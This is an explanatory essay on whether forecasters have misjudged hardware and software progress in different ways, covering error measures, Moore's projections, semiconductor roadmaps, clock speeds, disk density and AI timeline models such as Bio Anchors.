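# Do technology forecasters misjudge hardware and software progress in different ways?

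## Hardware progress, software progress and how forecast errors are measured

Technology forecasting is the practice of estimating what machines will be able to do, at what cost and by when. People have published forecasts about computers since the late 1950s, and enough target dates have passed for researchers to check many of the forecasts. A common folk claim, which has no standard written source, is that forecasters expect too much of software and too little of hardware. Some people think this bias has reversed in recent years, and others think the kind of forecast matters more than its subject.

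The question matters mostly because of AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, usually the ability to do nearly all human cognitive work. Many timeline models use effective compute, which is the physical computation used to train a system multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Modelers must therefore forecast both factors, and an error in either one changes the estimated date.

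An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times today's effective compute, and a forecaster expects physical computation to grow fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the target is about five and a half years away. If efficiency really grows only 1.5-fold a year, the wait is nearly eight years. But the two errors in the folk claim shift the date in opposite directions. If physical computation also grows eightfold a year instead of fourfold, effective compute again grows twelvefold a year and the original date stands.

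*AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes its own timeline model, discusses an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson that predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computation and algorithms then both improved faster than expected, and the same model with updated figures gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Both errors were in the same direction, which doesn't match the folk claim, though one model is thin evidence.

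Multiplying the two factors also assumes that more of one can make up for less of the other. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a research agenda from a group that studies AI forecasting, treats this as a natural assumption, since many tasks can be done either with crude software on a lot of hardware or with good software on less. It is unclear how far one can substitute for the other.

### What counts as progress

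Hardware progress means improvement in machines, usually measured by speed, storage and price-performance, the computing speed or storage that a dollar buys. Speed is normally the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic steps of computer arithmetic, performed per second. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts FLOP per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation, for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run much of today's AI. Those figures use theoretical peak speed and leave out electricity and cooling costs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) also tracks memory size, memory bandwidth and power consumption.

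These measures can give very different results. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares two Nvidia chips. The recent GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold. A forecast of a hundredfold improvement would have been too low for performance and too high for performance per dollar. The result also depends on the years chosen. For AI chips as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. But it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year.

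"Software progress" is a looser term, and people use it for at least three things. Often they mean what programs can do, such as beat a chess champion or write working code. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. On one composite score in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step before answering came out. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. Part of the improvement in capability comes from hardware and spending, however, because developers have also increased the computation used to train leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020.

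Algorithmic efficiency is a narrower measure of how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed result. If the best method of one year needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and a later method needs 10^23, efficiency has improved by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures both this and the rise in capability over time at a fixed budget of training computation. Efficiency is the kind of software progress that enters effective compute. Ho (2026) writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that some debates, including the one over when human-level AI will arrive, "depend enormously" on software progress.

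Delivery, meaning how quickly and cheaply organisations finish software projects, has a poor record. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. Most overruns were fairly small, but extreme ones were far more common than they would be under a bell curve. They also cite an analysis of 106 software projects at a single company, which took on average twice as long as originally estimated. Such experience may well contribute to the folk claim, but it is very little evidence about algorithms, because a payroll system can be two years late in a decade when methods for sorting data or recognising speech improve enormously.

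Some technologies combine hardware and software. A self-driving car needs cameras and other sensors, a computer that is fast and cheap enough to put in a car, and programs that can recognise a pedestrian and decide what to do. A robot needs motors, joints and batteries as well. If either one arrives late, any of these parts could have caused the delay, and the forecast alone won't show which. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, ran into a related problem when they scored old predictions for the US Army Research Laboratory. A forecaster might have meant a component, a complete system that someone could operate, or the ability that such a system would give its user.

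Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, the engineer Gordon Moore (1965) put the interval at one year and projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) expected the interval to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

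Deep learning is a way of making software by training a network of many layers of simple numerical units on examples, instead of writing the rules by hand. It became the leading approach to AI after 2012, when such a network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. These networks generally perform better when developers train them with more computation, which ties software progress to hardware progress more closely than before.

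### Trend forecasts and milestone forecasts

A trend forecast predicts that a measured quantity will grow or shrink at a stated rate. A milestone forecast predicts that a named achievement will happen by a stated date. Moore's 1965 projection is a clear example of a trend forecast because it has a quantity, a rate and an end year, although according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew the line through only five data points. Moore's article also predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications equipment, but he gave no dates for these achievements, so nobody can work out how early or late they came.

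The two kinds of forecast need different measures of error. For a trend, a convenient one is

E = log10(actual growth factor / predicted growth factor)

E is zero for a perfect forecast, positive when the forecaster underestimated progress and negative when the forecaster overestimated it. Suppose someone predicts that a chip's speed will double every three years, but it doubles every two. Over twelve years, the forecast is four doublings, or 16-fold growth, and the actual result is six doublings, or 64-fold growth. The ratio of actual to predicted growth is 4, so E is about 0.6. A forecaster who predicted 64-fold growth when the actual growth was 16-fold would score −0.6. This symmetry is the main reason for taking the logarithm.

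Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, scored forecasts of the cost of 62 technologies in much the same way. They compared predicted cost with actual cost, which inverts the ratio in E because costs fall as a technology improves. A predicted cost three times the actual cost therefore also means that the forecast underestimated progress.

E depends on how far ahead the forecaster was looking. Over twenty-four years, the same mistake about doubling times gives an E of 1.2, so forecasts should be compared over similar horizons, or by dividing E by the number of years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and treated each as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost moves each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate,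 so errors grow with the horizon even if the forecaster knows the average rate exactly. A single large E could therefore be bad luck, and is weak evidence of bias. A run of errors with the same sign, across many forecasts and preferably many technologies, would be stronger evidence.

For milestones, the measure is a ratio of waiting times:

(actual year − year of forecast) / (predicted year − year of forecast)

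In an invented example, an engineer predicts in 1980 that a machine able to fold any household's laundry will be on sale by 1990, and it goes on sale in 2005. The predicted wait was 10 years and the actual wait was 25, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the forecaster was too optimistic, and a ratio below 1 means too pessimistic. The direction is easy to mix up with that of E, because a high E means the forecaster was too pessimistic.

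Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, measured each forecast's error in years, which for the laundry machine is 15, and also whether the forecast succeeded. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, which is the same as a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. The ratio's advantage over the error in years is that it accounts for the length of the horizon. Being 15 years late is a serious miss on a ten-year forecast, but on a fifty-year forecast it gives a ratio of 1.3, which just counts as a success.

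The milestone formula can also be applied to a trend forecast. In the chip example, doubling every three years implies 64-fold growth after eighteen years. That growth took twelve years, so the ratio is about 0.67. Milestone forecasts can rarely be converted into trend forecasts, because most named achievements don't correspond to a value on any scale that people were measuring when the forecaster wrote.

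### Obstacles to scoring

Many old predictions are too vague to check. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, gives examples of both good and bad wording. Anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. A 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year, but it is unclear whether a chess program, or a program that does well only on IQ tests, would qualify. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the records of well-known futurists, found the predictions of one of them, John Naisbitt, too vague to score.

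Scorers of vague forecasts have to supply the missing precision themselves, which can change the forecast. Kott and Perconti turned statements of the form "it is possible, if research on Z goes well, that X will exist by 2020" into the assertion that X would exist by 2020. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 forecasts, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of reliable information about what had happened. Vagueness probably harms the software record more than the hardware record, because predictions about what programs will do tend to be made in words, while forecasts of components per chip are numerical.

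The milestone ratio cannot be calculated for events that have not happened, because they have no actual year. Leaving them out can distort the measured error. Of the roughly 60 expert forecasts that Mullins examined, only 19 had a date on which the event occurred, and those events came on average about six years earlier than predicted. That average makes the experts look too pessimistic, but only about one in six of their forecasts met the pass mark, and the average excludes the events that had not happened.

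A better approach is to calculate a minimum ratio for events that haven't happened yet. If someone in 1970 predicted an achievement for 1990 and it hasn't happened by 2026, the ratio is at least 56/20, or 2.8, and it rises every year. For recent forecasts, however, the minimum may be uninformative. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 breakthroughs that MIT Technology Review had predicted and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales. One explanation it considers is that 10 to 15 years was too soon to judge them.

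Developments that nobody predicted are the hardest to score, because there is no forecast to put into either formula. Kott and Perconti gave 81 military forecasts an average accuracy of 0.76 out of 1, but they didn't count technologies that had appeared by 2020 and that no forecaster had mentioned. They consider such omissions as serious as false predictions, and for a test of the folk claim, omissions may be worse. A trend forecast covers all the growth in a quantity, so if hardware improves more than anyone expected, the excess is included in E. But a list of milestones omits any achievement its author didn't imagine. If most hardware forecasts are trends and most software forecasts are milestones, the scores will tend to include underestimates of hardware progress but not of software progress, and the folk claim could look true even if forecasters were equally wrong about both.

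## Three answers to the question

### The folk claim

*The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) contains an early explicit version of the folk claim, though there may be older ones. Looking back on his own predictions, Gordon Bell, a former head of research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment, said his forecasts of software milestones such as speech recognition "tended to be optimistic", while his hardware forecasts had "usually been conservative". Even AI Impacts' research agenda on hardware, software and AI doesn't state the claim.

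In 1975, for example, Bell forecast that a million-dollar shared computer with eight megabytes of memory would cost $8,000 in 1997, a fall of about 20% a year. Bell and Gray count this as accurate. But Bell missed that mass production would push prices down further and let companies sell 100 million personal computers a year. So the main error in their hardware example is an omission, and the example comes from Bell's account of his own record.

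The best-known argument that software is bound to improve slowly comes from the computer scientist Fred Brooks. In *No Silver Bullet* (1987), he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain in programmers' productivity, or in the reliability or simplicity of software, within ten years. He divided the difficulties of programming into accidental ones, which come from the tools, and essential ones, which come from working out exactly what the program must do. High-level languages, which spare programmers from writing machine code, had raised productivity at least fivefold by removing accidental difficulties. But such gains are limited by how much accidental work remains. If it takes up half of a programmer's time, removing all of it only doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain is possible only if it takes up at least nine-tenths.

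In Brooks's account, the essential work stays hard because almost every part of a program is different, so a larger program has more distinct parts, not just more copies of the same ones. Programs must also fit the arbitrary rules of institutions and other systems, users keep asking for changes, and no diagram can show the whole structure at once. Brooks thought the hardest part was deciding precisely what to build, and that clients can't do this properly until they have tried a version. That would explain why software progress is hard to forecast as well as slow, since nobody can estimate the work before knowing what it is. Hardware was the exception among technologies. Its price-performance improved a millionfold in 30 years, doubling about every 18 months.

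Brooks was writing about building software, though, and slow progress makes forecasts too optimistic only if forecasters expect it to be fast. His essay suggests why they might, since it describes managers who wanted software costs to fall as quickly as hardware costs. Anyone who judges software by the pace of chips will expect too much of it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier was harsher in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, describing a "reverse Moore's Law" by which software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster. Like the record of late IT projects, neither argument is much evidence about algorithmic efficiency.

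It is less obvious why forecasters would underestimate hardware, since steady growth should be easy to extrapolate. One possible reason is that chips improve inside machines that look much the same from year to year. Another is that engineers expect growth to slow and lower their forecasts accordingly. Bell and Gray considered it "safe to predict" that the computers of 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997, but continuing the existing trend of 60% a year would have made them 10 billion times as powerful. Their figure followed an industry roadmap to 2010 and needed growth of only 16% a year after that. Such caution may turn out to be right, but a forecaster who always applies it will make forecasts that are too low for as long as the trend lasts.

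In eWeek's *Dont Sell Tech Growth Short*, a columnist describes a miss of this sort. In 1995 he projected that a $240 device would receive 610 kilobits per second by 2005. He got four times that speed from a device that came free with his internet service. For speed alone, E is about 0.6.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give a current version of the software half for AI. They write that the most visible early predictions underestimated how complex perception and common sense are, and how much software engineering it would take to reproduce them. They also rate trends in computation as a highly robust signal of where AI is heading and specific timeline predictions as a weak one. These ratings measure consistency and independence, not accuracy.

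It is less clear how common the early optimism was. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that overconfident predictions are as old as the field. She quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues think people exaggerate the early hype, and they list Shannon among the cautious. Since Shannon can be cited on both sides, a few famous quotations aren't enough to show how the field's forecasts erred.

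If the folk claim is right, E should be positive for most hardware forecasts, and the ratio of actual to predicted wait should be above 1 for most software forecasts. The gap should also appear when the same people forecast both over similar periods. Hardware forecasts that were too high about as often as too low would count against the claim, as would many software achievements that arrived earlier than predicted.

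The 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though not quite a forecast, illustrates how much depends on which predictions people check. Stork (2001), in *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001*, found that reality had passed the film in computer hardware, graphics and chess but had fallen far short in speech, language, vision, planning and common sense. Apart from chess and graphics, which owe a lot to software, this fits the folk claim. Wolfram (1998), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, thought the film had underrated software. Its spacecraft have rows of buttons under the screens where real designers later used menus, and its characters look at printed photographs and carry clipboards. Viewers remember the talking computer, which didn't arrive on time, but overlook the film's failure to predict menus.

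### Amara's law

The folk claim is easy to confuse with Amara's law. Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, said in 1978 that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) pairs this with a similar saying about one year and "five or ten years" that the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called a modern maxim in 1965. Both sayings are about how far ahead people look, and neither distinguishes hardware from software.

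The usual explanation is different too. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* attributes the short-run error to obstacles to adoption, such as purchasing procedures, staff training and compatibility with existing systems, and the long-run error to many separate changes building on each other. One of its examples, music compression, fits both halves of the law. The software worked well from the start, but the music business had no suitable licences or payment systems, and for some years it would have been reasonable to think people had exaggerated the software's importance. Streaming then reorganised the whole industry over two decades.

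Amara's law could still produce the pattern in the folk claim. If most software forecasts look a few years ahead and most hardware forecasts look decades ahead, software forecasts will tend to be too high and hardware forecasts too low, even if the subject makes no difference. Comparing forecasts over equal horizons would test this. Under Amara's law alone, both hardware and software forecasts should go from too high to too low as the horizon lengthens. A single ten-year miss like the eWeek columnist's is consistent with both the folk claim and Amara's law, and the columnist himself explained it with Bill Gates's version of the law.

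### The reversal view

Someone who holds the reversal view can accept that early forecasters expected too much of software, but argues that later forecasters overcorrected and relied on measurements from old or easy tasks. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued along these lines in detail in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of the AI timeline model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Cotra's estimates of spending and of the price of computation were fairly close. But she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, and later measurements showed growth of about 200%, or a tripling each year.

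Cotra's main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 contest winner, AlexNet, had halved about every 16 months. Efficiency therefore grew by about 68% a year, more than double Cotra's figure. She reduced this rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at human-level AI, which might also need progress on several separate problems. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the gap between her figure and the later one came from the measurement she started with, and the rest from her adjustment.

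Alexander thinks the starting figure was low because measured efficiency gains can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for matching AlexNet, while the most advanced systems still had a lot of room to improve. Neglect probably also played a part. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and Ho thinks only a handful of people really understand how much AI software progress matters.

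The comparison with later measurements comes from John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's timeline model, which had much the same error as Cotra's. Davidson's model was an updated version of Cotra's, so its error adds less support than it seems to.

The other part of the case is that people remember failed promises. Muehlhauser (2016), studying past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, had encountered the view that repeated over-hype should affect current expectations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) mentions failed predictions about self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and the simulation of nervous systems. Such memories plausibly lower people's estimates, but past failures are evidence, so citing them shows bias only if forecasters have given them too much weight.

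Deep learning also gives a reason to expect a change around 2012. Brooks doubted that AI would transform programming, partly because the techniques for recognising speech seemed to have little in common with those for recognising images. Deep learning is now used for both, so an improvement in one area can help in others. A forecaster who still expected each problem to need its own solution would have been too pessimistic.

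If the reversal view is right, most software milestones forecast since about 2012 should have come early, and efficiency should have grown faster than forecast. Software achievements that keep arriving late would count against it. So would evidence that forecasters were underrating efficiency long before deep learning, which is quite possible, since Bell and Gray wrote in 1997 that algorithms had been speeding up as fast as hardware. In that case the bias may never have reversed. Forecasters could always have been too optimistic about what programs could do and too pessimistic about how much computation they needed. The apparent reversal would have come from people checking the second kind of forecast instead of the first.

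### The forecast-type view

The forecast-type view grew out of a question about 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast in 1967. A panel later judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Richard Albright asked in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) whether drivers such as Moore's law had made computing more predictable. Moore had published his projection two years before the list, so forecasters could already see a trend and ask what cheap computing would allow.

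One can extend this suggestion to the idea that any measured trend is easier to forecast than any named achievement. Suppose an achievement depends on some quantity that grows steadily. The wait in years is then

t = log10(R / C) / g

where R is the level that the achievement requires, C is the current level and g is growth in orders of magnitude per year. A trend forecaster only needs g, and past data give a fair idea of it. A milestone forecaster also needs R, which is often unknown. If g is 0.2, or about 58% growth a year, and estimates of R differ by a factor of 1,000, the estimated dates differ by 15 years even if everyone agrees on the trend.

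Chess players have numerical ratings, so a forecaster knows roughly what R is. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a chess forecast in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook was an exception to the generally poor record of AI forecasts, perhaps because it used a widely accepted measure while most others had much vaguer targets. This exception is hard to explain under the folk claim but is what we would expect under the forecast-type view.

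The 1967 list consisted of named achievements, so its success in computing can't show that trend forecasts beat milestone forecasts. At most it suggests that milestones are easier to forecast when they depend on a trend that someone is measuring. The list also had a large gap. The economist John Kay points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that Kahn and Wiener expected terminals connected to a huge central computer, because they didn't foresee miniaturisation or processing cheap enough for people to own computers. Chips may also be a special case. The semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law in its official roadmap, and Moore remarked, in a passage that Sarma and colleagues quote, that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the curve. A trend that nobody is working to maintain could be much harder to forecast.

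Cotra's efficiency estimate is a difficult case for this view, because it was a trend forecast based on measurements and was still far too low. A defender could reply that the measurements covered six models and one old image task, which isn't the quantity she wanted to forecast. That is fair, but the view can't be tested if its defenders can excuse every failed forecast by saying afterwards that it used the wrong trend, so they need to choose the trend before they know the result.

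If the forecast-type view is right, trend forecasts should have small errors with no consistent direction, for both algorithms and chips. Milestone forecasts should have large errors for both hardware and software. A difference between hardware and software errors within one type of forecast would count against this view.

### Where the three answers disagree

| Point | Folk claim | Reversal view | Forecast-type view |
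|---|---|---|---|
| Did hardware forecasts run low? | Yes | Perhaps, but recently by less than software forecasts | Not consistently for trends; milestones could miss widely |
| Did software forecasts run high? | Yes | Yes before deep learning, but not since | Milestones often missed, but no more than hardware milestones did |
| Did the direction change after about 2012? | No | Yes, for software | Only if people began making different types of forecast |
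| Does forecast type explain the difference? | No, a gap remains within each type | No, recent forecasts of both types underrate software | Yes, the gap disappears within each type |

Forecast type is the hardest of these points to test, because type and subject usually go together. Even in Bell's account, the software forecasts were about milestones and the hardware example was a price. Forecasts like these fit the folk claim and the forecast-type view equally well, so more of them would not help decide between the two. The most useful evidence comes from the less common combinations: numerical forecasts of how fast algorithms will improve and dated forecasts of particular machines.

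## The record of forecasts about computing hardware

### Early computers

In the 1970s Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, interviewed many of the people who had built the first computers. He usually finished by asking how computing would develop over the next 10 or 20 years. An article in Communications of the ACM quotes many of the answers, which are a useful test because some people talked about hardware and others about software in reply to the same question.

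Donald Davies, who developed packet switching (sending data across a network in small separate blocks), thought semiconductors could still improve in speed and power by a factor of at least two and perhaps ten. How wrong he was depends on what he meant by speed. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives about 17% a year as the historical rate at which transistors became faster. That is 23-fold over 20 years, so even Davies's upper figure was too low by a factor of about two, and E is roughly 0.4. Whole processors improved much more, because engineers also found better ways to arrange the transistors. According to figures in eWeek, an Intel chip from 1993 was 7.8 times as fast as one from 1988, so five years brought most of the improvement that Davies's upper figure allowed for 20.

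Harold Hazen, a pioneer of control theory, said that the cost of a unit of computation had been halving every two or three years and would have to level off somewhere. He also doubted that components measured in microns (thousandths of a millimetre) could shrink much further. The most advanced chip that Moore described in 1975 had lines 5 microns wide, and by 2001 manufacturers were making them 0.13 microns wide. Costs didn't level off either. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year over 38 years, halving about every 17 months. But Hazen gave no date for the levelling-off, so his forecast can't be scored as false.

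The AI researcher Donald Michie expected programs to become research assistants in many sciences, including the study of machine intelligence, which would make the process self-reinforcing. He predicted that scientists in general would realise between 1980 and 1985 that this process had started, but they didn't. Even if we date the realisation to the early 2020s, it took nearly five times the longest wait Michie allowed.

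The hardware forecasts were too low and the software forecast was far too high, which fits the folk claim. But three people are a small sample, and each made a forecast about something different.

The article nevertheless concludes that everyone who ventured an opinion "got nearly everything right", probably because its author judged the direction of change and ignored the amount. Nearly everyone expected computers to become smaller, cheaper and better connected. Davies's summary, "slightly faster machines", was right about the direction but badly underestimated the amount. Some forecasts also contradicted each other, so they can't all have been right. John Pinkerton, who had worked on the early business computer LEO, said that the cost of communications doesn't fall, while Davies thought data rates on long-distance lines could rise by factors of thousands and the cost per digit could "come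 right down".

Forecasts of the market for computers erred in another way. *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, from the IT History Society, summarises a 2004 study by Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho of predictions made between the mid-1940s and 1964. They found that experts failed to see the potential of computers before 1950, became wildly optimistic in the 1950s, and grew more realistic from 1958. Sales also soared, which saved many of the optimists from being wrong.

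This weakens a popular argument for the folk claim, based on a remark attributed to IBM's chairman Thomas Watson in 1943 that the world might need about five computers. If Schnaars and Carvalho are right, that sort of pessimism was out of date within a decade. But they studied forecasts of sales and uses, and a forecaster can easily overestimate how many people will buy computers while underestimating what the machines will be able to do.

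### Moore's own projections

In 1965 a complex chip had roughly 60 components, and Moore projected about 65,000 by 1975, a thousandfold increase. Moore (1995) checked the result in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* and reported that the most complex device of 1975 was a memory chip with 32,000 components. The forecast was about twice the outcome, so E is −0.3. That is a very good forecast for ten years of such fast growth, but the error is in the opposite direction from the one in the folk claim.

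In 1965, Gordon Moore expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970, or by about 37% a year. The average fall in Farmer and Lafond's transistor data is 39% a year, though that average doesn't directly test his forecast for 1970.

Moore had a reason for changing the trend in his 1975 projection. Annual doubling since 1959 had raised the number of components about 65,000-fold, which he split into three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made room for 32 times as many components in the same area, which together account for a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, meaning better circuits and less wasted space. By 1975 the best memory chips had hardly any wasted space left, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He concluded that growth would have to slow to about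 a doubling every two years.

Moore was right about the slowdown but wrong about when it would begin. His calculation implied an immediate change, but he delayed it until the end of the decade because he knew Intel had a larger memory ready to announce and another in development. Both were charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which store data as packets of electric charge. Engineers then discovered that particles from the chips' packaging could wipe out stored data, and that CCDs were especially sensitive to them. Neither product went on sale, and growth slowed immediately.

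If annual doubling had continued for the full five years, a chip would have had nearly six million components by 1985. At the rate Moore says the industry actually followed, which was roughly the combined pace of larger chips and finer lines, it would have had a little under two million, so E is about −0.5. Moore explained that he had based the forecast on "too much information".

Saying that Moore's law has been right since 1965 would therefore be misleading. Mollick (2006) contrasts the praise for it with its actual performance. A forecaster who kept assuming annual doubling would have predicted a millionfold increase between 1975 and 1995. The actual increase, to the 64-megabit memory chips that Moore expected in 1995, was about 2,000-fold.

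### Limits that failed to appear

Engineers have often predicted that chips were about to stop improving. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) reports that people were predicting the end of optical lithography, the use of light to print patterns on chips, as early as 1977. Others said in 1986 that it was finished, but manufacturers were still using it in 2014.

Moore had similar doubts. In 1995 he admitted that he and others had once thought conventional optics would fail at one micron. He then said he had trouble believing the industry would be comfortable at 0.18 microns and had no idea what would happen beyond that. The industry reached 0.18 microns in 1999 and 0.13 two years later. He also worried about money, since a piece of manufacturing equipment that cost about $12,000 in 1968 was going to cost $12 million. He thought finance might control the pace of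 progress, a concern that is harder to dismiss than his doubts about optics.

Official forecasts were similarly cautious. The semiconductor industry publishes a roadmap that sets out what each part of the supply chain will need to achieve. According to ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), the 1994 edition assumed that line widths would shrink by 30% every three years, but they shrank by 30% every two years. A 30% reduction in width roughly doubles the number of components per unit of area, so at the assumed pace density would have increased fourfold between 1995 and 2001. It increased eightfold, which is twice the forecast increase (E = log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3).

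The 1999 edition was too cautious as well. Semiconductor Digest notes that manufacturers reached the edition's 2002 target a year early and, as of the 2001 edition, expected to reach its 2005 target two years early. The roadmap teams still projected a return to the three-year cycle after 2001. Andrew Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, added to this projection in his slides, "but….so we have said before". Publishing the forecasts helped to make them wrong, because companies treated the roadmap's dates as targets to beat.

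Peter Coffee, the columnist whose broadband forecast was four times too low, also forecast processor progress in 1995. He compared a $390 Intel chip from 1988 with a faster $501 one from 1993 and calculated that speed had grown 45% a year and price 5%. At those rates, a processor in 2005 would run at 870 MHz, cost $790 and have 42 times the speed of the 1993 chip. He considered this daring at the time, since many people thought Intel's designs were too complicated for clock speeds to keep rising as they had. In 2006 he could buy a 2 GHz chip with two cores for $320. He concluded that price-performance was almost 12 times better than he had forecast.

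Coffee probably overstated how far his forecast fell short. He credited each core of the new chip with 60% more work per clock cycle than the 1993 chip, so the two cores together did 3.2 times as much. But his forecast had already allowed for three times as much, and he left this out of the comparison. He also compared an eleven-year result with a ten-year forecast. If we correct both errors using his own figures, the forecast he had thought bold was still about four times too low, and E is 0.6.

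### Clock speeds

Coffee advised readers in his column not to underestimate the growth of technology, but clock speeds had already stopped growing when he wrote it. Clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor completes per second, doubled about every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted 30 GHz by 2010. This was well below the trend, since doubling every 18 months from the roadmap's 2002 figure of 2.3 GHz would have led to more than 90 GHz by then.

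The roadmap teams were more careful, but their forecasts also failed. Their 2001 edition projected clock speeds of 1.7 GHz in 2001, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Kahng explains why they expected growth to slow. Clock speed had been doubling with each generation of chips. About half of this growth came from faster transistors, and the other half came from dividing the work into shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each cycle. Every step needs some time to store its result and pass it on, which limits how short it can be. Designers were close to the practical minimum, so the teams reduced the projected growth to a doubling about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that.

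Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004. Ten years later, Semiconductor Engineering reported that standard commercial processors still hadn't doubled that speed. If we use 3.8 GHz as the figure for 2010, clock speed grew 2.3-fold from 2001 instead of the projected 6.8-fold, and E is about −0.5. Gelsinger's figure was about eight times too high.

The cause was power consumption. Faster chips used more power, and smaller transistors leaked current even when idle, so processors became too hot. Forecasters knew about the problem. An Intel research director showed in 1999 that the heat per unit of area was heading for that of a nuclear reactor, and Kahng's slides list power and leakage among the main difficulties. The roadmap teams expected engineers to manage the problem, as they had managed earlier ones.

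Roadmap figures are partly requirements, which Kahng lists as a tension in roadmapping, and a missed requirement isn't quite the same as a false forecast. Even so, the 2001 roadmap fits the folk claim poorly, because its teams erred in opposite directions on the same general subject. They projected clock speeds that were far too high, while Semiconductor Engineering observes that the industry has tended to put smaller transistors into production sooner than the roadmap's dates.

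The same roadmap contains a milestone forecast that manufacturing on silicon wafers 450 mm across, up from 300 mm, would begin in 2013. In 2014 an industry panel was still discussing whether the change would ever be worth the cost.

### Disks and their replacements

Hard disks don't depend on transistor size, so they are a fairly independent test. The first one, in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch, and density grew by about 50% a year from then to 1971, according to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit sq in*. The long rise in disk density became known as Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate.

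Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?*, assumed that storage density would keep growing by about 40% a year. On that assumption, a small drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold about 40 terabytes (TB) and cost about $40 in 2020. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report about the study, gives 14 TB for the same drive without explaining the difference. It also says that a typical 500-gigabyte drive cost about $100 at the time. The study's forecast therefore implied that the price per terabyte would fall from about $200 to about $1 in eleven years.

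By 2014, Kryder and Kim's forecast of a drive with 20 TB on each disk in 2020 looked hopeless. The Register (2014) found that drives of the same physical size held 500 to 667 GB per disk, and that density would have to rise 44-fold in six years to meet the forecast. In 2020 the largest drives for data centres held 20 TB in total, according to TechTarget's *Enterprise HDDs hit 20 TB, boost throughput in 2020*. Seagate later planned to reach 40 TB in about 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap*, with 4 TB on each disk, a fifth of what Kryder and Kim had forecast for 2020.

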